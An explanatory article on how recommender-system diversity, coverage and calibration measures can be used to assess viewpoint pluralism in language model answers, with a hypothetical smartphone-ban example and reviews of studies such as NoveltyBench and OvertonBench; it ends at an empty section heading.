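# Using recommender diversity metrics to measure viewpoint pluralism in language model answers

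## What are recommender measures, and what is pluralism in a language model?

Recommender systems are algorithms that choose which films, songs, news stories or products an online service shows each user. Researchers found long ago that a list can suit a person's tastes and still be poor, for instance because its items all resemble each other. They therefore developed measures of how varied a list is, how much of the catalogue it covers, and how closely its mix of items matches the mix of the person's past choices.

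Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a related problem. When people ask them questions on which the public disagrees, an answer can be fluent and free of factual error but present only one viewpoint, that is, one distinct position that some people hold on the question. Researchers use "pluralism" to mean a model's capacity to represent diverse human values and perspectives. Measuring it involves checking whether a selection of views represents the wider range. Recommender researchers already do something similar with films.

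### Lists, catalogues and their measures

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "recommender system" for personalized content selection in many domains, including social media, news aggregators, streaming services, online shops and advertising. Unlike a search engine, a recommender often works without a query, so it has to predict what the user wants from what they did before.

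*Recommender Systems*, an introduction to the field by Castells and Jannach (2023), describes the task in terms of a set of users, a set of items called the catalogue, and a function that estimates how useful each item would be to each user. The system shows the user a ranked list of the items with the highest estimates. The estimates are commonly based on the user's history of ratings, views and purchases. Items also have categories. For films these are usually genres, and one film may belong to several.

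For almost two decades, researchers judged recommender systems largely by the error in their predicted ratings. Castells and Jannach argue that accuracy is not enough, because a person's mood may change even when their tastes are stable. The same person may want a comedy one evening and a documentary the next. If a system can't predict which one they want, it does better to recommend some of each than to fill the whole list with one.

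Diversity is the variety within a list. Almost everyone knows "Orinoco Flow" by Enya and "Highway to Hell" by AC/DC, so a list with both is not novel, but it is highly diverse because the songs are so different. A list of two similar, obscure songs would be novel but not diverse. The usual measure, intra-list diversity, is the average distance between all pairs of items in the list. It requires a way to calculate the distance between two items, but no list of categories.

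Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation*, distinguish two kinds of coverage. Catalogue coverage is the share of all items that appear in at least one list, and subtopic coverage is the share of all categories that appear. The two can differ greatly. A film service with 10,000 titles and 20 genres could cover every genre with a few dozen titles. Work on viewpoints uses the category sense, so coverage there means the share of the viewpoints on a question that appear in an answer or a pool of answers.

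Calibration measures how closely the mix of items in a recommendation list matches a target mix, which comes from the user's history. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, trace the term to a 2018 paper by Steck, which gives the example of a user who had watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. About 70% of that user's recommendations should be romance and 30% action. Researchers usually split a film evenly among its genres, so a film with four genres counts as a quarter of each. Calibration can work against diversity, because a perfectly calibrated list for a user who has watched only romance contains only romance.

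Calibration has a different meaning in weather forecasting and other areas of machine learning, where it refers to the accuracy of stated probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated in that sense if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. Recommender calibration concerns only the shares of a mix, not stated probabilities, and a model could be good at one kind of calibration and bad at the other.

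Diversity and coverage do not depend on whether the items are any good. Castells and Jannach note that random recommendations typically score extremely high on diversity and extremely low on relevance. A language model can fail in a similar way by listing positions that nobody holds or would defend. Its answers therefore need a separate measure, validity, which is the share of the viewpoints in an answer that people support or find defensible.

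### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) provides the definitions that later surveys have adopted. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values.) An answer is correct if somebody can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety. The set of all reasonable answers to a question is its Overton window, a term from political science for the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

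This definition requires only evidence or support, not both. As long as nobody can settle the matter, a hypothesis with some evidence and hardly any adherents counts as reasonable, and so does a popular belief with no evidence. The definition also doesn't give a number for "significant", so anyone who wants to compute something must supply one.

Overton pluralism means presenting the whole window of reasonable viewpoints, which a single answer can do. Sorensen and colleagues require the model's output to equal this window, so a model can fail by leaving out a reasonable view, which lowers coverage, or by including an unreasonable one, which lowers validity.

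A model has distributional pluralism with respect to a population if, over many answers to the same question, it gives each response about as often as that population does. If 30% of people hold a view, about 30% of sampled answers should express it. Sorensen and colleagues call such a model "well-calibrated" with respect to the population, the same sense the word has for recommenders. They see simulation as its main use, such as testing a survey on a model before giving it to people. One drawback is that the model will often express a harmful opinion if that opinion is common. Another is that for many open-ended questions, nobody has data on how common each response is.

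Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to adopt a particular perspective faithfully on request, such as that of a school of philosophy, a culture or a political party. The risk is stereotyping, because people within a broadly defined group disagree with one another.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey by Wu and Bodhwani, applies all three kinds of pluralism to one invented question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The possible positions are to expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. A test of Overton pluralism checks whether the answer covers the positions that people support. To test steerable pluralism, the tester might tell the model to prioritize people with limited mobility and check whether the response does so coherently. To test distributional pluralism, the tester needs figures for how many people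 support each position, say 50, 30 and 20%, and compares them with how often each position appears in the model's answers.

That last comparison needs a measure of the gap between two sets of shares, and the simplest is total variation distance. Take the difference between the two shares for each view, ignore the signs, add up and halve:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The result ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the distributions have no view in common. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of a group prefer option A and 20% prefer option B, but a model simulating the group picks A 20% of the time and B 80%. The shares differ by 0.6 for each option, and half the sum of these differences is 0.6. This means that 60% of the model's answers would have to switch option for the shares to match.

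Overton and distributional pluralism can conflict, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. Most people give one opinion when asked what they think, so a model that answers in the same proportions as the public will tend to give one opinion at a time, whereas Overton pluralism requires each answer to set out every reasonable view. Media scholars have an older version of this dispute. In *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) describe a contrast between "reflection", under which media content mirrors the proportions found in society, and "openness", under which all people and ideas get equal attention. Reflection is close to distributional pluralism, while openness resembles Overton pluralism but is stricter, since an answer can present every reasonable view without giving each the same space. The question is also unsettled in practice. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues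 interviewed twelve people at a Dutch broadcaster, a news organization and a library about diversity in their recommenders, ideas of what the word meant varied greatly.

### Why people want pluralistic models

Part of the case for pluralism concerns whose preferences a model serves. Developers often train models on human ratings of answers, and Sorensen and colleagues object that the usual method fits the model to an average preference and treats the variation around it as noise. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, warns against a "Silicon Valley default" set of preferences. Sorensen and colleagues found some early support for this worry when they compared then-current models before and after alignment training, using opinion surveys from Japan and the United States and a personality questionnaire. In almost every comparison, the model's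 answers were further from the distribution of human answers after training.

Other arguments concern society as a whole. Many people value the acceptance of competing values in itself, and exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) adds an argument from scale. Language models now play a part in academic writing, journalism and Wikipedia articles, and how prominent a topic is in what people read influences public attitudes and, through them, political agendas. If a handful of models supply much of that reading, the few companies that make them decide which topics are prominent.

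Proponents concede that these arguments have limits. Peter and colleagues point out that a narrower range of outputs is not a fault in itself, because training that makes a model more accurate and less toxic also removes possible answers. A badly drawn window produces false balance by placing fringe positions next to well-supported ones. A customer-support system that varied its answers to match public opinion would be of little use.

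### Matching the parts

A recommender measure is a formula over items, lists, catalogues and histories. None of these are marked in a language model's answer, so whoever applies the measure has to decide what counts as each one.

| In a recommender | In a test of a language model |
|---|---|
| Item | A whole answer, a paragraph or a single claim |
| List | One answer, or many sampled answers together |
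| Catalogue | The viewpoint set: the list of viewpoints against which testers score the answers |
| User history | The views of a population, or those of the person asking |

Search engines offer a precedent in which the match is fairly easy. Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020), in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, were concerned by evidence that reordering search results can change users' opinions. For the query "Should Zoos Exist?", they treated the ranking as the list and each document as an item with exactly one label, on a seven-point scale from strongly opposing to strongly supporting. Their target was the mix of viewpoints in the whole ranking, and they measured how far the top results departed from it. The measure can therefore detect a viewpoint that is ranked low but not one that is missing from the ranking, so a ranking in which every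 document defends zoos would count as perfectly fair.

The first difficulty in applying recommender measures to a model's answer is deciding what counts as an item. A paragraph of advice may contain three positions, a statistic and a disclaimer. If the whole answer is the item, it can carry several viewpoints at once, like a film with several genres. Many researchers use smaller units. *More Is Not More*, a study from July 2026, uses a language model to extract "atomic opinions" from each response and discards factual statements, procedural advice and hedging before measuring anything. PluralEval, a test described in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), also extracts atomic opinions, groups them into clusters, and then checks which clusters a response expresses. The choice of unit affects the result. If an answer makes nine claims for one view and one for its rival, scoring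 it as a whole shows only that both views are present, while scoring each claim also shows the nine-to-one imbalance.

The list being measured may be a single answer or many answers pooled together. Peter and colleagues, who asked models for solutions to climate change, sampled 50 answers to each wording of the question and pooled the key terms from all 50. Pooling shows what a model tends to produce over time, which is the right basis for distributional pluralism, but it doesn't show what a single reader sees. Wu and colleagues describe the same distinction in online shops. A shop that shows everyone the same five dissimilar best-sellers gives each customer a varied list but promotes only five products overall. Another shop may show each customer products from just one category, but vary the category between customers, so that every list is monotonous even though the shop promotes a broad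 range. Overall variety is therefore not the average of the variety within each list, and reporting one gives little information about the other.

A shop has a list of the items it can recommend, but no such list exists for opinions, and a model composes its text freely, so testers have to draw up the set of viewpoints themselves. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar responses, and then polling people on which groups are reasonable, keeping only those with a minimum level of support. Peter and colleagues instead grouped key terms that the models produced, which gave them 48 climate topics. This takes less work and suits their purpose of tracking which topics gain or lose prominence in training. But a solution that no model mentions cannot enter the set, so its absence will not lower any score.

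In a recommender, the individual user's history sets the target. Applied directly to a language model, this would mean giving each person the opinions they already hold. The 2026 review of human-centered models classifies such personalization as steerable pluralism, while Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a neighbouring subject, because predicting one user's preferences correctly does not show that a system represents disagreement among many. Distributional pluralism instead requires the history of a population, and testers call the shares in that history the reference distribution. The choice of population can determine the result. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups of equal size have opposite preferences, and the model reverses the preferences of each. When the groups are combined, both the people and the model split evenly between the two options, so the distance between them is zero even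 though the model misrepresents each group badly.

### A worked example

The following example is hypothetical, and so are all its figures. The question is whether schools should ban smartphones. A survey finds five views, each respondent holding one of them:

- A: ban phones for the whole school day (40% of people)
- B: ban them during lessons only (30%)
- C: let each school decide (15%)
- D: ban them for younger pupils only (10%)
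- E: have no restrictions at all (5%)

A tester asks each of two models the question ten times. Model 1 gives much the same answer every time, setting out A, B, C and D side by side. Model 2 argues for a single view in each answer, and the view changes from one answer to the next.

| View | Share of people | Model 1: answers containing the view | Model 2: answers containing the view |
|---|---|---|---|
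| A | 40% | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| B | 30% | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| C | 15% | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| D | 10% | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| E | 5% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The survey shares are the reference distribution. The viewpoint set is A to E if the tester accepts 5% as enough support. If the threshold is 10%, the set is A to D, and leaving out E no longer counts as an omission for either model. With ten answers that each give one view, shares can only change in steps of ten percentage points, so Model 2 could not have matched the 15% for C or the 5% for E.

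The two models resemble the two shops, except that both models' pooled answers contain the same four views. Someone who asks Model 1 once reads all four positions but doesn't learn which of them is popular. If they asked Model 2 instead, they would read a case for one position, most often the whole-day ban, and would have to ask several more times to find out that its answers sometimes support other positions.

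## Does a large difference between answers mean a wide range of views?

A measure that compares a model's answers with one another will rate Model 2 in the smartphone example as more diverse than Model 1, even though each of Model 1's answers contains four views and each of Model 2's contains one. Researchers still use such measures widely because these measures don't require a list of viewpoints.

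### Distance, entropy and the Vendi score

Intra-list diversity is the average distance between all pairs of items in a list, and ten answers make 45 pairs. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, call it arguably the most frequently used measure of diversity in recommendation, partly because it works with any distance measure. Researchers often compare films by genre. If two films have four genres between them and share one, their distance is 0.75.

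Answers have no genres, so researchers usually use embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like coordinates on a map with hundreds of dimensions. Developers train the model to put texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated texts. Subtracting the cosine from 1 gives a distance.

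Entropy starts from shares instead of distances. The tester sorts the answers by view, either by hand or by clustering their embeddings, and works out the share p of each view:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy H is 0 if every answer expresses the same view, and it is highest when all the views are equally common. Most people find entropy values hard to interpret, so ecologists, who apply the formula to species, convert them into an "effective number" by raising e to the power H. Five equally common views have an effective number of 5, which falls if one of the views dominates.

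The population in the smartphone example has an effective number of 4.0 and Model 2 has 3.6. Model 2 is slightly less varied than the public, mainly because it never argues for E (no restrictions). But the effective number does not depend on which views are present. A model that argued for E four times, D three times, C twice and B once would also score 3.6, even though it never argued for A, the most popular position. If the tester counts every view in every answer, Model 1 scores 4.0, the same as the population, even though it leaves out E and mentions D as often as A.

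Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, combine the two approaches. Their score requires no labels. The tester calculates the similarity between every pair of answers, arranges the results in a square table and divides every entry by the number of answers. The table's eigenvalues, which show how the variation among the answers divides into independent directions, then add up to 1. The Vendi score applies the effective-number formula to the eigenvalues as if they were shares:

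VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to the number of answers, when they have nothing in common. If the tester sets the similarity to 1 for two answers with the same view and 0 for two with different views, the score equals the effective number, so Model 2 again gets 3.6. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes what the method adds to older ecological indices, which assume that the shares are known and ignore similarity between species.

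### An average distance favours the extremes

Suppose a tester places answers on a stance scale with points at −1 (strongly against), −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 (strongly in favour). One model gives ten answers, five at each end. Another gives ten, two at each of the five points. The second model covers the wider range of opinion, but its intra-list diversity is lower.

| Measure | Five answers at each end | Two answers at each of five points |
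|---|---|---|
| Intra-list diversity | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| Smallest distance between any two answers | 0 | 0 |
| Effective number of stances | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 2.8 |

In the first model's answers, 25 of the 45 pairs have one answer from each end and a distance of 2. The other 20 pairs have a distance of 0, so the average distance is 50 ÷ 45, or 1.11. If the model replaced one of its extreme answers with a neutral one, it would express one more position, but the average distance would fall to 1.09.

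Ohsaka and Togashi prove that, for items along a line, the lists with the highest average distance between items take items from the two ends, which makes many of them redundant. They then generated 1,000 random points in an ellipse and had an algorithm pick 128 of them, each time choosing the point that most increased the average. All the chosen points were at the left and right ends of the ellipse. When the same method chose from real films, it had picked films with identical sets of genres by the 23rd choice.

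A model could therefore raise its score on a contested question by alternating between the two most extreme positions and dropping everything in between. Using the smallest distance instead of the average doesn't help, because it is zero whenever any two answers coincide. The effective number ranks the two models correctly, but it treats "strongly against" and "mildly against" as no more alike than "strongly against" and "strongly in favour". The Vendi score can account for how close stances are on the scale. The figures in the table assume that similarity falls steadily from 1 for identical stances to 0 for stances at opposite ends.

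### Variety between answers and within them

If Model 1's ten answers are word-for-word identical, every distance between them is zero, so its intra-list diversity is 0 and its Vendi score is 1, the lowest possible values. For Model 2, we can count two answers as 1 apart when they argue for different views and 0 apart when they agree. 35 of the 45 pairs then differ, which gives an intra-list diversity of 0.78. If we instead measure diversity among the views within a single answer, Model 1 scores higher than Model 2.

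The same problem occurs with real answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model record what each response compared time to. Most responses gave one metaphor, but 132 of the 750 offered several to choose from. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 across all responses and 1.9 among those that gave a single metaphor. Much of the apparent variety came from a minority of responses that resembled Model 1's, and five of the models produced most of these.

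### Differences of wording and topic

Recommender research often calls a list diverse if its topics vary. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (Mulder, Inel and colleagues, 2021) argues against this standard because a news list can meet it by putting an article about the coronavirus next to one about a farmers' strike. For media scholars, diversity would mean different opinions on the coronavirus measures. Counting differences in language does not solve the problem, because different language can describe the same perspective.

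Answers to the same question hardly vary in topic, but their embeddings still depend on wording, length and choice of examples as well as on the view expressed. Two answers in favour of a smartphone ban may have quite different embeddings if one discusses exam results and the other bullying. "Schools should ban smartphones" and "Schools should not ban smartphones" share nearly all their words and the same subject, so their embeddings may be close together despite their opposite stances.

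The metaphor researchers had a language model label the core idea of each response from an earlier study, using 100 responses to each of 15 prompts. Responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70, compared with about 0.11 for responses to different prompts. One in five of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8. These were pairs such as time as a river and time as a thief, not opposed stances, so the evidence for contested questions is indirect.

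Such high similarities also make the Vendi score hard to interpret as a count of views. If two answers express entirely different ideas but have a similarity of 0.7, the eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15 and the score is 1.5 instead of 2. Ten answers with ten different ideas, each 0.7 similar to all the others, would score only 3.2.

Scores can also rise when the range of ideas hardly changes. Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Across all the models' responses, effective rank, a close relative of the Vendi score, rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. That count is also uncertain because the labelling model could not classify many of the more poetic responses.

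Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures more systematically. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in only one respect at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how different the topics were. A good measure should rank the sets in the right order. The average pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but on real text its correlation with the correct order fell to roughly half, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The Vendi score did better, with an average correlation of 0.77, and the best measure reached 0.88. The results for individual measures also depended on the embedding model. Since the categories were Wikipedia topics, even the best result shows only that a measure can detect a range of subjects, and the same measure could still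 fail to detect a range of stances.

Results were more encouraging in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), where eleven people judged whether the two GPT-4o answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. For requests for advice or opinions, embedding distance correlated at 0.79 with the majority's judgement, and differences in vocabulary at 0.69. LLM judges, which are language models that score another model's answers, agreed with the majority every time when told to look for different views or perspectives. Embeddings therefore carry some information about perspective. But this category had only 15 pairs, and its example is a request for Mother's Day gift ideas, on which few people hold opposed positions.

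### Do people notice the variety?

Even a correctly measured distance between two answers may not match the difference a reader notices. Recommender researchers have studied this question longer than language model researchers have. Castells and Jannach describe research in which people noticed different levels of diversity in recommendations, and in which diversity could make them more satisfied.

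The most direct test is *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations* (2022), in which Jannach, Jesse and Bauer ran several studies with over 500 participants. They compared people's impressions of lists of films and recipes with different versions of intra-list similarity, the counterpart of intra-list diversity. The score could be a good proxy for perceived diversity, depending on the exact version, and they concluded that researchers need to validate it for each application. In contrast, *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) describes user perception as usually not matching the measurements.

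Part of the problem may be that researchers chose the distances without asking users. Robinson made this complaint about music recommendation in *People know how diverse their music recommendations should be; why don't we?*, and found in user studies that listeners have a clear idea of what diversity means to them. The survey *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a criticism that distance-based scores don't match users' experience. It also describes work that used genres instead, because they correspond better to what people perceive. Labelled viewpoints are the equivalent of genres for model answers.

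Intra-list diversity also does not depend on the order of the items, but Castells and Jannach point to indications that the position of the dissimilar items affects how varied people find a list. If an answer argues for a ban in its first four paragraphs and mentions the objections in its last sentence, moving the objections to the top would not change its score, but it might give a hurried reader a different impression.

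### How alike are models' answers?

Several recent studies have used these measures, or similar ones, to test whether language models keep giving the same answers. Researchers call this homogenization or, borrowing a term from image generation, mode collapse. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) explains that this matters for pluralism because, when people hold diverse values, a homogeneous model's outputs are inevitably biased towards one part of the distribution.

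For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 prompts that should produce varied answers, most of them from real conversations with ChatGPT, and sampled ten answers to each from 20 models. They counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, and they trained a classifier to apply this rule. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of the pairs held back for testing. They avoided raw embedding distance because it can exaggerate trivial differences such as paraphrases.

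The average number of distinct answers out of ten ranged from 1.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.7 for Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model. Larger models in the same family tended to be less varied. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers also wrote eight answers, which were more diverse than those of most models, even though the writers all worked or studied at one institution. A model could give more distinct answers and still score lower on a second measure, which gives no credit for repeats and also accounts for the quality of each answer. Llama 3.2-1B scored 2.8 out of 10 on this measure and GPT-4o scored 3.3, although GPT-4o gave fewer than half as many distinct answers.

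*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) also compared models with one another. It sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended queries from more than 70 models and gave detailed results for 25 of them. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a query was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. If models tend to give similar answers, a user can't get a much wider range by consulting several of them.

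Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much of this is convergence of ideas. Random pairs of responses in the original study had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but most such pairs answer different questions. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes that figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Some of the effect remains under the stricter comparison. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. Newer models also give similar responses. In the 15-model test, which included models from 2026, the average similarity between responses from the same model was still about 0.8, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river.

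Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that keeps making this comparison might be faithfully reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses to three prompts but discarded them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them. A baseline is easier to get for contested political questions, because opinion surveys often report how people answer them.

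Jain and colleagues add that sameness is a fault only for some tasks. If a question has one correct answer, every response should contain it. Models gave about two different answers on average to such questions at higher temperatures, which make output more random, and with general instructions to be diverse. A single diversity score averaged over all kinds of prompts would rise with these errors as well as with any real gain in the range of opinions.

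### Detecting collapse

These measures are most useful for noticing that a model has settled on one answer. Suppose an update makes Model 2 argue for the whole-day ban every time. Its effective number falls from 3.6 to 1.0, and a tester can see the change without knowing what the public thinks. If the answers have become near-copies, the Vendi score and the average distance will also fall, and neither measure needs labels. Comparing a model with its earlier version, on the same prompts and with the same embedding model, also avoids having to decide how much similarity is normal.

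The Vendi score can detect a partial collapse that a count of categories would miss. Friedman and Dieng applied it to image generators and found that some produced every category in a labelled dataset, but their images were still less diverse than the originals. A language model could likewise mention every view on smartphones across its answers but repeat the same argument each time it gives a particular view.

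When a score is low, the tester still needs to read the answers, because only their content distinguishes Model 1 from a model that expresses a single opinion. Both would get a low score.

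## Can coverage measure whether an answer represents the reasonable views?

Coverage compares a model's answers with a list of viewpoints, whereas diversity measures compare the answers with one another. Coverage can therefore show that a model never argues for letting pupils use phones freely, or that one answer sets out four positions and another only one. However, somebody has to draw up the list and decide when an answer contains one of the listed views.

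### Catalogue coverage and subtopic recall

Ge, Delgado-Battenfeld and Jannach (2010), in *Beyond Accuracy*, separate two things that recommender researchers call coverage. Prediction coverage is the share of items that a system is able to recommend. A film with too few ratings may fall outside it. Catalogue coverage counts only the items that the system actually recommends over some period:

Catalogue coverage = number of different items in the pooled lists ÷ number of items in the catalogue

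Measured coverage depends on how many lists the tester collects. It rises quickly at first, and Ge and colleagues recommend finding the point at which adding more lists hardly changes it.

Search engine researchers needed a measure for a single list. Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003), in *Beyond Independent Relevance*, consider a student who wants to read about all the main approaches to machine learning. If a search engine ranks each document only by its own relevance, the top results may repeat one another. Their measure, subtopic recall, is the share of a topic's subtopics that the first K documents cover between them:

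Subtopic recall at K = |subtopics(d₁) ∪ … ∪ subtopics(d_K)| ÷ n

Here n is the number of subtopics, and the union sign ∪ means that a subtopic counts once even if several documents cover it. One test query was about current applications of robotics. Assessors read newspaper articles and identified 35 applications, including spot-welding and inventory control. If the first ten articles in a ranking covered 14 of these, subtopic recall at 10 would be 0.4.

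Subtopic recall has the same form as Overton pluralism. If we replace the query with a contested question, the subtopics with the reasonable viewpoints, and the first K documents with a single answer, subtopic recall becomes the share of the Overton window that the answer contains. Catalogue coverage doesn't work here because it pools lists that different people see.

Zhai and colleagues admit that the boundaries of subtopics are "inevitably vague and subjective", and the same is true of viewpoints. In the smartphone example, a tester could treat the whole-day ban, the lessons-only ban and the ban for younger pupils as versions of one position, which would reduce the viewpoint set from five members to three. Coverage would then fall from 0.8 to 0.67 for Model 1's answer and rise from 0.2 to 0.33 for Model 2's, even though both answers were unchanged. Zhai and colleagues also point out that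 a yes-or-no judgement doesn't capture partial coverage, such as when an answer mentions a position in half a sentence.

### One answer or ten

With the original five views, the two models score as follows:

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage per answer | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Coverage of the ten answers pooled | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weighted coverage per answer | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Weighted coverage of the ten answers pooled | 0.95 | 0.95 |

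Only the per-answer figures bear on Overton pluralism, and the pooled ones don't distinguish the two models at all.

Pooled coverage also needs a large sample. Suppose that in the long run Model 2 argues for E (no restrictions) in 5% of its answers, as often as the public does. A sample of ten answers would still contain no argument for E about 60% of the time. A tester would need 59 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

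The weighted version counts each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Each of Model 1's answers contains views held by 40, 30, 15 and 10% of people, so each scores 0.95. Four of Model 2's answers score 0.40, three score 0.30, two score 0.15 and one scores 0.10, for an average of 0.29. A model's average score is the probability that a randomly chosen person would find their own view in a randomly chosen answer.

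Weighting can reward a model that gives one view per answer for repeating a heavily weighted view. If Model 2 argued for the whole-day ban in every answer, its weighted coverage per answer would rise from 0.29 to 0.40, while its unweighted coverage per answer would stay at 0.2. Only the pooled figure would show the loss of variety, dropping from 0.8 to 0.2.

None of these figures depends on the length of an answer. Zhai and colleagues dealt with the equivalent problem for rankings by measuring the reader's effort, counting one unit for each document and one for each subtopic the reader has to process in it. An answer from Model 1 takes 5 units. Someone who reads Model 2's ten answers in random order needs about seven of them, on average, to meet the same four views, and reading seven answers takes 14 units.

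### Why coverage needs validity

Because a model can raise its coverage simply by listing more views, Wu and Bodhwani pair it with validity. If H is the set of views that people support or find defensible, and M is the set of views in the answer, then:

Coverage = |M ∩ H| ÷ |H|

Validity = |M ∩ H| ÷ |M|

The sign ∩ means the views that the two sets share. In search, these measures are called recall and precision.

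Suppose a model lists all five views on smartphones and adds five that no one would defend, such as requiring every pupil to make phone calls during lessons. The answer has coverage of 1.0 and validity of 0.5. An answer from Model 1 has coverage of 0.8 and validity of 1.0. A tester who looked only at coverage would prefer the first answer.

The minimum level of support affects both measures. With a 10% minimum, which excludes E, an answer that lists A to E has full coverage but a validity of 0.8. With a 5% minimum, mentioning E would raise coverage and leave validity at 1.0.

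Testers also have to merge duplicates. If an answer gives the whole-day ban in three different wordings and adds one position that nobody holds, its validity is 0.75 when each wording counts as a separate view, but 0.5 when the tester merges them.

Validity is harder to measure than coverage. To calculate coverage, a tester checks the answer for each view on a fixed list. To measure validity, the tester must judge every position in the answer, including those not on the list. A view may be missing from the list because no reasonable person holds it, or because the survey was too small to include anyone who does.

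Even an answer with full coverage and full validity may give one view far more space than another. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measured this in models' explanations of medical decisions, where some values favour one choice and others favour the alternative. The average coverage of the values, counting both sides equally, was 0.86. A score based on how much of the explanation went to each side averaged only 0.61, which suggests models may write more about the values that support their own recommendation.

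### Asking people whether an answer represents them

To avoid having to define what counts as a mention, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked the people who hold each view. For their benchmark, OvertonBench, described in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, they recruited 1,208 people in the United States to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions they used, 15 were political and came from Model Slant, an earlier study of how biased people find models' answers. The other 45 came from PRISM, a collection of questions that people from many countries had asked chatbots. These included "Do you believe in God?", "Is piracy theft?" and "Can politicians be trusted?"

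Each participant received three questions at random, so about 60 people dealt with each one. For every question they did three things:

1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated how far each one represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

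The researchers identified viewpoints from the votes by adapting an algorithm from Polis, an online tool for large group discussions. The algorithm groups people who vote alike, without fixing the number of groups in advance. For each question, the researchers tried many settings and kept the grouping with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other one. Each group represents one viewpoint. An advantage of this method is that the participants determine which statements belong together, so no language model has to interpret the statements.

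The silhouette scores averaged 0.38 out of a possible 1, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe as moderate separation. Participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and disapproved of 6%. For statements from other groups, they approved of 49% and disapproved of 38%. These figures are limited evidence that the groups are distinct, because the algorithm formed the groups from the same votes and would tend to put people who agree together even if the boundaries between groups were partly arbitrary.

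A viewpoint counts as covered if its group gives the answer an average rating of at least 4, labeled "mostly represented". Coverage for a question is the share of groups whose average rating reaches this level, and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage across all questions. The weighted version counts each group in proportion to its size.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) also describes PluralEval, which looks for people's claims in an answer instead of asking them how well it represents them. An answer can contain a person's claim without satisfying that person. Suppose the supporters of every view on smartphones give Model 1's answer a 3, because three-quarters of it describes positions they reject. Model 1's coverage in OvertonBench would then be 0, not 0.8. Model 2 would still score 0.2 if its one-sided answers pleased the people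 who agreed with them. Nobody yet knows how strong this effect is with real participants. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the question of how length and hedging affect the ratings to future work.

OvertonBench also has no equivalent of validity. Its formal definition requires an answer to match the Overton window exactly, but the score measures only how much of the window the answer covers. Adding a view that nobody holds lowers the score only if raters dislike the addition.

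### A majority or an average?

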